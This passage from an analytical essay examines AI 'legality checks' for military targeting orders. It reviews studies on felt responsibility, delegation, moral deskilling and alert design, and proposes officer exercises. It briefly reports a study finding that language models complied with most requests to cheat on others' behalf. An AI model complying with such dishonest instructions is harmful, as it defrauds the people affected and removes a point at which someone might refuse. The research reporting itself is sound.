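*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes the closest experiment to a legality check. Cadets acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They worked one block without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

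The result for the conservative AI is worrying because an AI that urges restraint is much like a legality check. If cautious advice also makes people feel less responsible, an army can't avoid the problem just by limiting the software to warnings. Yet the cadets' time estimates, the indirect measure, showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases. Their ratings and time estimates evidently measured different things, so an army that used only one could reach the wrong conclusion.

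How much choice the system leaves also affects how responsible people feel. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) asked 274 people to oversee an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or only one. In the last emergency, every option led to a crash. Participants with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

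The participants with one option did not shift responsibility to the developer, whose responsibility rating was much the same in every group. According to the paper's abstract, they did not shift it to the AI either, although the results show a significant difference between the ratings that people with one option and people with six gave the AI. People may have stopped feeling some of the responsibility without assigning it to anyone or anything else.

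For a legality check, this counts against blocks. A warning leaves the officer at least two real options, to continue or to stop, while a block she can't lift leaves her only one. Keeping a choice may mean less accurate decisions, since participants made better decisions only when the AI left a single option. Faas and colleagues also warn designers against pseudo-choices. Their participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. An acknowledgement box that everyone ticks also gives officers little real choice. The experiment used civilians and a delivery drone, and nobody was hurt, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a headquarters.

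### Asking a machine to do it

Officers may ask an AI to draw up the plan as well as advise them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do for them. In the first, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others told a machine how to report them.

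| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" makes the cheating obvious, while turning a dial towards profit gets much the same result without the person having to say what the machine should do.

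The comparison fits planning software with a built-in legality check better than a legality check alone, which doesn't carry out orders. Suppose Ortiz tells such software, "Find a lawful way to destroy the depot by 06:00." She has set a goal, as people did with the dial, and the software will decide how to describe the people living next door. She would find it harder to avoid the issue if she had to write down who they were and why the attack was worth the risk to them.

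Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and AI models responded to instructions. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied with about 60 to 95 per cent. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance, and newer models have since replaced all four. The comparison still shows a risk in automating staff work, because each captain whom software replaces is one fewer person who might refuse.

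The stakes in these experiments were cents rather than lives, and nobody worked in a team. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a person in the die game, and they asked for only slightly more in a tax game. Most of the increase in cheating came with vague controls, which an army can choose not to use.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* gives some evidence about who will rely on AI most. People who could split money with a stranger gave less when they involved an AI in the decision. Those who usually care about others were more likely to involve it than selfish people, as were those who held the AI more responsible. Perhaps the AI appealed most to people who would otherwise have felt guilty. But people who already intended to keep more money may have been more likely to involve the AI, so this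 comparison doesn't show that the AI made them less generous.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) and *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) point in opposite directions on the separate question of whether other people then blame the user less.

### Could a flag support an objector?

Seeing other people refuse can also make it easier to resist an order. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly dangerous electric shocks, and 65 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In one variation, the volunteer sat beside two actors posing as fellow volunteers. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 4 of the 40 real volunteers went on to 450.

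Milgram thought the two rebels gave the volunteer the idea of refusing, confirmed that the shocks were wrong, and showed that nothing terrible happened to people who refused. He also thought their departure left the volunteer more plainly responsible for what came next. An AI flag could give a captain the idea of objecting and confirm her suspicion that an order is wrong. But it can't show her that objecting is safe, because software has no career to lose, and it can't give her the support of a fellow officer who objects beside her.

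Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggest that the social part of Milgram's effect may not carry over to AI. People who faced a human group when making moral decisions described tension and fear of judgement. Some who faced an AI gave it little authority, and one asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" Participants who saw the AI's reasoning were more receptive and treated it as a guide or a confirmation, without feeling that they had given up control. This offers some hope that flags that come with reasons could persuade the captain, though the colonel may be as unimpressed as the participant who asked that question.

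A flag can probably influence what an officer privately thinks. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that AI advice affected choices in nine moral dilemmas about as much as human advice did. Advice to respect a moral rule influenced choices, which is encouraging because a flag is advice of that kind. Advice to accept a sacrifice for the greater good had little effect. Tossell and colleagues' results partly conflict with that last finding, since about half of the US cadets they studied changed their answer after an assistant advised them to minimise total deaths. Some of those cadets mentioned trust in the assistant when explaining their choices. Neither study required anyone to defy a superior.

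Another of Milgram's variations may be a better model for a flag. Two experimenters gave the orders, and at 150 volts they began to contradict each other. Nearly all of the 20 volunteers stopped at that point. An official flag might work as a second authority that contradicts the colonel, rather than as a rebellious colleague. If so, its effect would depend on how much authority the army gives it. The flag would put an authority on a captain's side if her standing orders let her pause until it is resolved, but it might add little to her own opinion if the regulations call it "informational".

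An exercise could find out. A role player posing as a colonel gives each officer an unlawful order, and the organisers randomly assign the officers to one of four situations:

- Nobody objects and no flag appears.
- A flag appears on the officer's screen only.
- The same flag appears on her screen and the colonel's.
- A fellow officer, briefed in advance, objects aloud.

The organisers should record whether she objects, asks for clarification or carries out the order. If a flag on her own screen increases objections about as much as the fellow officer does, it can stand in for a dissenting peer. If only the shared flag helps, it probably works by forcing the colonel to respond. If 65 per cent of officers obey when nobody objects, the army would need about 95 officers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 45 per cent. About a dozen per group would be enough to detect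 an effect as large as the one in Milgram's experiment. The organisers should also repeat the exercise with lawful orders and false flags, to check that flags don't make officers refuse everything.

### Would officers lose the ability to judge?

Moral deskilling is the loss of the ability to make moral judgements through lack of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor took the idea from sociological work on factories, where machines and new management methods made craftsmen's skills redundant. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) summarises her argument in order to criticise it. Vallor holds that moral skill is a habit, which people acquire by watching good examples and by repeatedly making decisions in situations where mistakes matter. She thinks soldiers face those situations only in war, and that neither a classroom nor a simulator can replace them. She concludes that if AI takes people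 out of war, the humans who supervise the machines will have no wisdom to offer.

Hovd objects that this separates military virtue entirely from other virtue, as if courage in battle had nothing in common with courage elsewhere. If that were true, civilians could hardly oversee an army, because they would have no basis for judging it. Most soldiers would not acquire military virtue either, since few see enough combat to form a habit. Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who intervened at My Lai and whom Vallor also admires. Thompson's family valued integrity and denounced the racism around them in Georgia, and he had been a boy scout and was active in his church. Hovd doubts that combat was the main reason he intervened.

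Hovd's objection is convincing for orders like the ones at My Lai, where Thompson didn't need legal training to recognise a massacre. It is less convincing for Ortiz's warehouse. She wouldn't have learned from a good upbringing that a clinic keeps its protection when it treats wounded fighters, or that she should ask how old the map is. Those are professional skills, and an officer who lets software handle them for two years could plausibly get worse at them.

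A legality check is also a milder case than the one Vallor had in mind, because it leaves the officer in the war and takes over only part of her thinking. It could still narrow the questions she asks. Hovd retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger whose sniper team in Afghanistan in 2004 met a girl of about five or six. She was herding goats as cover while she spotted for the Taliban. Scharre notes that the law of war made her a combatant and so a lawful target, but nobody on the team considered shooting her. A legality check that applied Scharre's reading of the law would have cleared the shot. Officers who get used to checking only for a flag on the screen could lose the habit of asking whether they should fire.

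In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply this concern to staff work. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to work out what is right in a particular situation. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things, and Ringquist and Thompson reason that repeatedly deferring to a machine also becomes a habit. Commanders' judgement could therefore get worse even if an AI improved every decision they used it for.

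They offer no measurements of anyone's judgement, and they don't want armies to give up AI. In their view, an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence. A legality check could even give officers extra practice. If Ortiz reads the reasons behind a flag and argues about them with her legal adviser, she may think about proportionality more often than before. She gets no such practice when no flag appears and she takes that as approval.

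Some legal scholars see a particular danger in tools that turn proportionality into numbers. The law gives no formula for deciding when expected civilian harm is excessive. For years, however, US forces used "non-combatant cut-off values", which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a superior. The number determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful, but critics argue that it made anything under the limit feel acceptable. Suppose the limit is ten and Ortiz expects eight deaths. She may not go on to consider whether eight is excessive, although it plainly could be if the target is a single broken radio mast.

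US doctrine had dropped these values by 2018, but the same problem could return if a check displays "8 expected, limit 10" beside a green tick. The criticism is based on the history of targeting and research into anchoring, not on an experiment comparing commanders with and without such numbers. A number can also help, because an officer who sees "8" can't ignore that people live there. It does harm when she compares it only with the limit and doesn't weigh it against the target's military value.

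### Evidence from colonoscopy

Nobody has followed officers over time to see whether a legality check weakens their judgement. The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The system highlights possible polyps on the live video. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date, so the researchers could compare how well doctors worked without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

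They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, this share fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

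A fall this large within three months is a reason to doubt that experience protects people. But the study was observational, and one of its figures suggests that something else may also have changed. In the later period, doctors working with the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations, which is also below the old unaided rate. Doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, but a change in the patients or a heavier workload would also explain the figure. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one. The study had no comparison centres that had never used AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

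Even if the AI caused the whole decline, it may have changed the doctors' habits more than their knowledge. A doctor used to waiting for a highlighted box may search the screen less actively, and might recover after a few weeks without it. An officer's legal judgement could fade more slowly than the ability to spot polyps, because it involves reasoning about rules and evidence over minutes or hours. However, doctors can learn from laboratory results whether they were right about a growth, while an officer may never find out who was in the building. The study is a good reason for an army to test its officers, but the size of the doctors' decline can't be used to predict the results.

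### Ratings, reasons and practice without the check

Felt responsibility is easy to measure. After each order in an exercise, officers could answer "If this order turned out to be unlawful, how responsible would you be?" on a scale from 0 to 100. They should then rate the colonel, the legal adviser and the software's makers separately. The ratings shouldn't have to add up to 100, because Ortiz can hold the software's makers responsible without feeling any less responsible herself. The ratings should also be anonymous, because an officer who thinks her superior will read them may feel pressure to write 100.

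The army should randomly assign officers to work with or without the check, then compare the two groups' ratings of how responsible they feel. With about 64 officers in each group, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. It should also compare how often the officers call the intelligence cell. Lower ratings among officers with the check may not matter much if they still call just as often as the others. High ratings should not reassure the army if those officers have stopped calling.

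Writing down their reasons might help officers keep feeling responsible for their decisions. For any order that isn't urgent, the officer could write two or three sentences on what the target is, who might be harmed and why the attack is lawful. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated less when they had to spell out what they wanted. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis says interfaces should make it harder to hide behind the machine. Written reasons also leave a record, and Filler argues that such records can sharpen a commander's accountability.

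But even the people who wrote explicit rules cheated more often than those who reported the rolls themselves. Officers will also copy last week's reasons or ask a chatbot to write them. The army could guard against this by having a senior officer pick a few orders each month and ask the officers who wrote them to explain them aloud, without a screen.

Only practice without the AI check can show whether officers are losing the ability to judge orders, and it may also prevent the loss. Ringquist and Thompson recommend training in staff work both with and without AI, partly because commanders will sometimes lose access to it. Such training can probably make up for the real decisions officers no longer make if Hovd is right that soldiers build on abilities they already have, but not if Vallor is right that only war teaches moral skill.

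An army could test this over a year by randomly dividing officers into three groups. The first would work without the AI check, the second with it, and the third with it except for one day a month, when lawyers would go through the officers' answers with them at the end of the day. All three groups would judge a new set of test orders without the check at the start, after six months and after a year. The first group is needed to show whether scores changed for some other reason, such as a heavier workload.

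Suppose each officer judges ten unlawful orders at the end of the year, mixed with lawful ones, and those who never had the check catch 70 per cent. If the correlation between one officer's judgements is 0.2, the army needs about 100 officers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 60 per cent among those who had it. Using the scores from the start of the year would reduce the number needed somewhat. The test should include doubtful orders as well as obvious ones, since officers will probably still recognise an order to commit a massacre however long they have used the software.

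The days with the check switched off should test the headquarters too. Hovd thinks deskilling is most likely to come from a change in what a military institution is able to do, not in the character of its soldiers. An army that trusts its check might cut legal advisers or stop updating the paper procedure for stopping a strike. On those days, the organisers should see whether Ortiz can reach a lawyer within ten minutes and whether anyone still knows who has the authority to say no.

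If unaided scores fall only among officers who never practise without the check, then relying on it weakens their judgement and monthly practice prevents this. If scores fall just as far in the group that practises monthly, the army will have to schedule practice more often or have officers make some real decisions without the check. Otherwise it will have officers who can't recognise an unlawful order when jamming cuts them off from the software.

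## Decide what the system says, and when

Two legality checks could catch the same breaches and still affect officers differently if one shows a green light and the other has them give their own view first. The earliest detailed design comes from Ronald Arkin and his colleagues, who in about 2009 had to decide what information an armed robot should give its operator before an attack and who could overrule the robot.

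### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

Arkin's *ethical governor* controls the robot's weapons. It intervenes after the robot has chosen an attack and before it fires:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares them with a list of *prohibitions* from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the robot can't fire.
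3. It looks for an *obligation*, a rule of engagement that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, the robot can't fire, even if the attack would be lawful.
4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage, and cancels the attack if even the best choice does too much harm for the target's importance.

The third step is stricter than most proposed legality checks, which test only whether the law forbids an attack. On Scharre's reading of the law, the girl spotting for the Taliban was a lawful target, but a governor would still have held fire if no obligation on its list covered her.

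The team built a prototype and tested it on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, and the governor stopped the attack because they were in a cemetery. In another, it found a way to bomb a convoy without hitting a nearby hospital or apartment block, though the bomb could still kill people in a taxi. The designers made up the weapon data and the limits on acceptable damage, and they assumed the robot could identify its targets accurately. So the demonstration showed that the software applied its rules as written. With an old map like the one in Major Ortiz's case, it would have failed at the first step.

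The *responsibility advisor* interacts with the people who send the robot out. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe how an operator logs in with the date of her last training and picks a mission a commander has already approved. The screen shows each obligation to fire, and she ticks a box to confirm she understands it. She also reads about similar cases from the news, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since her training, and types her name to accept responsibility.

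Anyone at the console can stop an attack at once, but two people must authorise an override to fire when the governor forbids it, ideally the operator and her immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off an explanation of each rule she may be breaking. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this override, so that the system could err only by not firing.

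The design's single override setting is risky because it reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an attack, and then an ambulance drives into view and the governor also decides against firing. If the override is still on, it reverses that decision and permits the robot to fire. The two-person rule ought to prevent this, but a legality check should store "stop" and "go ahead" as separate commands.

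Arkin and colleagues had built only part of the advisor. The software they demonstrated covers the steps before a mission, and they describe the overrides as a design. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played a new user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared in two scenarios. They were still testing whether the advisor made users follow the law more closely. It may not, because Skitka found that displaying the word "verify" beside every instruction made no difference to students in a flight simulator.

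### Should the officer answer first?

An officer who records her own view before seeing the check's output has to look at the order, at least briefly. The best evidence that this helps comes from an experiment about food. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The researchers called these three designs "cognitive forcing".

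| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing (three designs combined) | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of what they had lost. The three designs did not differ significantly, so answering first may be no better than a half-minute delay. Oddly, the people who answered first didn't do better, even though their first step was the same as working without AI. Either many of them gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed, or they put little effort into an answer they knew they could change.

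People defer to AI most readily when they are unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports that language models changed participants' beliefs 89 per cent of the time when participants had little confidence in their first answer, and 44 per cent of the time when they had a lot. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, people moved about halfway from their own assessment towards the AI's, whether or not the change was an improvement, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect. A check could therefore let officers answer "unsure" and refer those who do to the intelligence cell or a legal adviser before it shows them anything.

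Officers can also stick too firmly to their first answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People accepted the AI's correction only 34 per cent of the time when it correctly contradicted their first answer, and kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong to contradict it.

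The illustrative model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose officers who answer first still recognise 70 per cent of unlawful orders, but accept only 34 per cent of the correct flags that contradict them. With a check that flags 80 per cent of breaches, about 4.4 of 20 unlawful orders would go ahead, compared with 6 without a check and 4.8 when officers accept nearly every flag but have mostly stopped looking for breaches themselves.

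Time is the main objection. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, discusses strikes in which AI writes the recommendation and the whole decision takes less than 90 seconds, which is too short for anyone to write a considered paragraph. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends a statutory minimum decision time for autonomous lethal attacks. The food experiment gives some support for a fixed delay, but a battery under rocket fire may not have 30 seconds to spare.

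Officers may not like the procedure either. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to prefer and trust the designs they did worst with when the AI was wrong. An army therefore shouldn't choose a screen by asking officers which one they like. It should compare their first answers on seeded orders with those of officers who have no check. If officers with the check catch fewer breaches in their first answers, they are just filling in a box to reach the AI's answer.

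### Can the check say "lawful"?

There is a case for letting the system call an attack lawful. False doubts can delay a lawful attack that would protect other soldiers, and a nervous lieutenant may want reassurance that she is allowed to fire. But the software can't establish that an attack is lawful from a description alone, and its assurance does little to help the officer in court.

If the system only flags problems, officers will read silence as approval, and they will be partly right. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Warnings on some false headlines modestly reduced belief in them, but made false headlines without a warning seem more accurate. The researchers also showed mathematically that a rational reader could judge unmarked headlines more accurate, because a missing warning is evidence of accuracy when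 somebody is checking.

The same reasoning applies to orders. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, 20 of them unlawful, the good check stays silent on 935, of which 4 are unlawful. When the check is silent, the chance that an order is unlawful falls from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. It would be false to tell officers that silence means nothing, and they would soon work that out.

Silence is misleading when it has more than one cause. If the check has lost its connection, the risk is still 2 per cent, nearly five times what the officer assumes. The risk could be even higher if the map is out of date in a town where people are moving to escape the fighting. The screen should therefore always display "no breach found", "not enough information to check" or "check not working".

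A "no breach found" message also needs to state what information the check covered. For Ortiz's warehouse, it could read: "No breach found in the information supplied. Building use comes from a map dated 12 March. No information on who is inside now." The last two sentences matter most, so the army should not put them behind a "details" button. Commanders will still stop noticing such sentences if they appear on every order, so the message should mention only gaps that could change the answer.

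An exercise can show how officers understand the wording. Organisers could disconnect the check without telling the officers, then count how many notice and how many approve orders as quickly as before.

### Reasons and missing facts

Officers need to know why the system flagged an order so that they can act on the flag or recognise a false alarm, but studies suggest that explanations don't reliably help people judge AI advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, notes that explanations can make people accept both correct and incorrect advice more often without improving the joint performance of people and AI. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when its answer was wrong. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not help expert dermatologists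 either. More detail reduced aversion to AI in the Israeli experiments, which raises the same concern that explanations may lead people to accept incorrect advice.

People probably treat a fluent explanation as a sign of competence instead of working through it. This is most dangerous when the explanation supports going ahead. If the check produced four neat paragraphs on why shelling the warehouse was proportionate, Ortiz would be less likely to wonder about the ambulance, and she could paste the paragraphs into her own written reasons.

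Other kinds of information seem to work better. According to *Is That Clear?*, sources can help people reject wrong answers, and questions designed to make people reason can help them recognise flawed claims. But both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

A legality check could therefore give reasons for flags but no arguments for clearances. Each flag would state the relevant fact, its source and date, and the rule the order might break. When an important fact is missing, the software would display a specific question, such as "Who last watched the entrance, and when?" Ortiz can answer that or find someone who can, whereas a general reminder to consider civilians gives her no specific question to answer.

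The army can test the software's explanations by showing officers false flags, some with persuasive reasons and some without. If officers accept the ones with reasons much more often, the explanations are making the software more convincing without improving the officers' judgment. Fewer calls to the intelligence cell would be another bad sign.

### Warn, require an answer or block

Hospitals have years of experience with this choice, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous doses and sometimes the law. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes how hospitals added alerts to their software after the state limited opioid prescriptions. Some alerts only informed doctors of the limit, while others asked them to tick "yes" or "no" to say whether they were complying. One administrator, who thought some doctors might not know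 the law, described alerts that stopped doctors from prescribing more than the law allowed.

Sources define "hard stop" differently. In the North Carolina study, it is an alert that the doctor must answer before going on. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, it prevents the doctor from going on, sometimes until she has consulted an expert. An army that orders a "hard stop" from a supplier could get either, so the contract should describe what the officer has to do.

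Warnings that officers can ignore take the least time but also get the least attention. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that medical staff responded far more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that didn't. But people who are interrupted too often learn to dismiss the alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that doctors can override more than 90 per cent of medication alerts, and that false alarms can make overriding a habit.

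Required answers work best if the answer takes some thought and someone else will read it. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes a trial in which doctors who prescribed antibiotics for illnesses that don't need them had to write a reason in their own words, which colleagues could see in the patient's record. If the doctor wrote nothing, the note "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" appeared in the record instead. Doctors who cancelled the prescription didn't have to explain anything, so prescribing took more effort than cancelling. A small pilot found no significant effect, but according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, inappropriate prescribing in the larger trial fell by 7 percentage points more than in the comparison group, a useful but modest gain.

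*Blocks* are the surest way to stop an unlawful order that the software recognises. They also do the most harm when the software is wrong, and people with only one option tend to feel less responsible. Holland Michel adds that the more explicitly a machine's refusals serve the law, the less agency the user has in obeying it. If he is right, this loss of agency is a bigger problem for a legality check than for an ordinary safety catch.

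Blocking an action makes sense when software can apply the rule without judgement. A limit on how many days of opioids a doctor can prescribe is one such rule, and a ban on striking the coordinates of a hospital on a no-strike list may be another, but proportionality requires judgement. An army could block orders that name a protected site or openly describe killing prisoners, and require a written answer to other flags. It could reserve silent warnings for matters that can wait, such as a missing form.

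Requiring written answers is practical only if the check is reasonably accurate. At 65 flags per 1,000 orders and two minutes per answer, officers would spend a little over two hours writing. The more sensitive setting considered earlier produces 165 flags, which would take five and a half hours to answer, and officers would soon start writing perfunctory answers such as "checked, OK".

The override rate can be high even when officers take the check seriously. Of those 65 flags, 49 are false, so officers who judged every one correctly would still override 75 per cent. At the more sensitive setting they should override 89 per cent, close to the figure that worries hospitals. An override rate near zero would be more alarming, because officers would be cancelling lawful attacks whenever the software flagged them. The army needs to know how often officers override *correct* flags, which it can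 measure with seeded orders.

### Who can override, and with whom?

One person should always be able to stop an attack. Arkin's two-person rule is a sensible start for going ahead despite a flag, but his choice of second person, the operator's immediate superior, is a poor fit for a legality check because that superior may be the colonel who gave the order. A legal adviser or an officer from another unit would be better placed to refuse.

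A second officer adds little if the two rely on each other, as the two-person crews in Skitka's study may have done. The second officer should therefore see the order and the evidence, but not the first officer's answer, and give a judgement before reading the AI's flag.

Berger and colleagues studied a related method, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers tested the method by combining judgements that people had already made alone, not by running a live experiment. The tree beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

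The tree has two weaknesses for legality checks. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who received AI advice, and about 17 points less accurate than people working alone. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. The tree also treats a disagreement the same way whether the officer or the AI considers the order unlawful, so an officer who correctly thinks an order is unlawful could be outvoted by the software and a colleague.

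The second weakness is easy to fix by letting the first officer's objection always stop an order, and requiring a second officer only when she wants to go ahead despite a flag. Suppose each officer, working alone, recognises 70 per cent of unlawful orders, the check flags 80 per cent of them, and these judgements are independent. About 3.5 of 20 unlawful orders would go ahead under the tree, compared with about 2.6 after this change. If the second officer recognised 90 per cent, the number would fall to about 1.7.

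This would send about 54 orders in every 1,000 to a second officer, nearly all of them lawful. A headquarters could probably cope with that by day but might struggle at 3 a.m. It also needs a rule for when no second officer answers. An order that can wait should wait, but if delay would lead to deaths, the army could let one officer go ahead, provided that she states the emergency and a reviewer examines the decision afterwards.

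The rule has failed if "emergency" becomes the usual explanation, if the same two officers always approve each other's overrides within seconds, or if officers call round until they find someone who will agree.

### Options instead of verdicts

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, would not have AI give verdicts. They want it always to generate several courses of action, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. They argue that people would treat a single option as authoritative. The system could remind officers of the rules, but people would interpret them.

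French and Lindsay's most useful example concerns Haditha, Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. According to an analysis they cite, the marines missed visual signs that a car was harmless, including that it rode too high to be full of weapons and explosives. They imagine a system that reports only, "Apparent civilian car detected. Not carrying a heavy load." This message draws attention to facts without telling anyone what to do, and it could come before anyone has committed to an answer.

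The proposal is attractive for planning, when Ortiz may not have considered waiting until dawn or sending a patrol. But officers will assume that an official system offers only lawful options, so listing three options implicitly clears all three. The designer also decides what goes on the list, and if all three options involve shelling the warehouse, Ortiz is choosing only how to shell it.

French and Lindsay don't test the idea, and one of their main examples is disputed. They say the USS Vincennes's computer misidentified the Iranian airliner and the crew deferred to it, but Kahn and colleagues give the opposite account.

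An army that tries this should check how often officers choose the first option and whether that changes when it shuffles the list. It should also include "do nothing yet" in every list and check whether anyone picks it.

### Limits signed in advance

Another approach is for commanders to make their judgements in advance, when they have time to think. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous systems that act too fast for people to supervise, too slowly for people to stay focused, or beyond the reach of communications. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse.

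A directive would describe the system and the conditions it can work in, the missions the commander authorises, her legal obligations, her goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also specify the records the system must keep. She would prepare it with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators, and rehearse it in simulations that slow down fast events or speed up slow ones. The commander who signs it would need to know the system in detail. Devitt suggests that the commander's superior should also understand the system and accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

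This differs from Arkin's login screens, where an operator accepts rules that other people wrote. Devitt also holds that a commander who received only partial or misleading information can't be morally responsible for what she signed, just as a patient's consent depends on what the doctor told her.

The same method could work with a legality check. At noon, Ortiz writes that nobody may shell a building unless someone has watched it within the last six hours. At 02:14, the check compares an order with that limit and displays, "Last observation 31 hours ago. Your limit is 6." She will find it harder to dismiss a rule she wrote herself, and she made the judgement long before the 90-second rush.

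Devitt acknowledges the main weakness, citing extensive evidence that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can foresee every complication. She hopes that directives will work better for machines, whose functions designers can restrict. But the people and buildings around a target change too. A clinic can move into a nearby building an hour after Ortiz signs. Her limits also need an expiry date, and meeting them should never count as proof that an attack is lawful. If several commanders sign identical directives, or one commander signs the same directive for every operation, signing has become a formality.

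### One order, two screens

Suppose Ortiz receives the warehouse order at 02:14, with the same old map in the check and the same ambulance on the drone feed. On the first screen, a light turns green and she presses "approve". The second has a form with four steps:

1. She writes what the target is, who might be harmed and how she knows.
2. She chooses "go ahead", "stop" or "unsure".
3. She reads the check's output, including the date of the map and any question about missing facts.
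4. She gives a final answer and says what, if anything, changed her mind.

| | Green or red light | Judgement-first form |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | The order, the colour, her approval and the time she took (20 seconds) | Her description of the target, both answers, the information the check lacked and how she dealt with it |
| What an investigator could learn | That she saw green and approved | Whether she thought about civilians before or after the check did, and whether she answered its question |
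| What it invites her to skip | The drone feed, the age of the map and any thought about who is inside | The drone feed, if she copies "warehouse, no civilians" from her staff, and a fresh look at her first answer |

The form gives her two chances to see the ambulance, though she could still miss it. She first has to write how she knows that nobody is there. The check then includes a question about who last watched the entrance, which she would have to think of herself with the green light.

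Now suppose the map is up to date and the check raises a flag. If the flag is only a red light, she might well override it, because it gives no reason and she knows from experience that three in four are false. With the form, she has just written "empty warehouse" when the check displays a message that the building has housed a clinic since 4 May, along with the source. One of the two statements must be wrong. She could still insist on her own, as many people in Berger and colleagues' data did, but she would have to explain why and persuade a second officer who hasn't read her answer.

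The form might take her three minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the light. The extra time hardly matters for an attack planned the day before. If rockets are already landing on her troops, the army could replace the first two steps with the limits she signed at noon and ask her only what has changed since.

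## Stop a clearance from serving as cover for an unlawful act

The judgement-first form helps an officer who wants to know whether an order is lawful, but one who has already decided to break the law can fill it in too, and may end up with a tidier record than an honest officer who hesitated.

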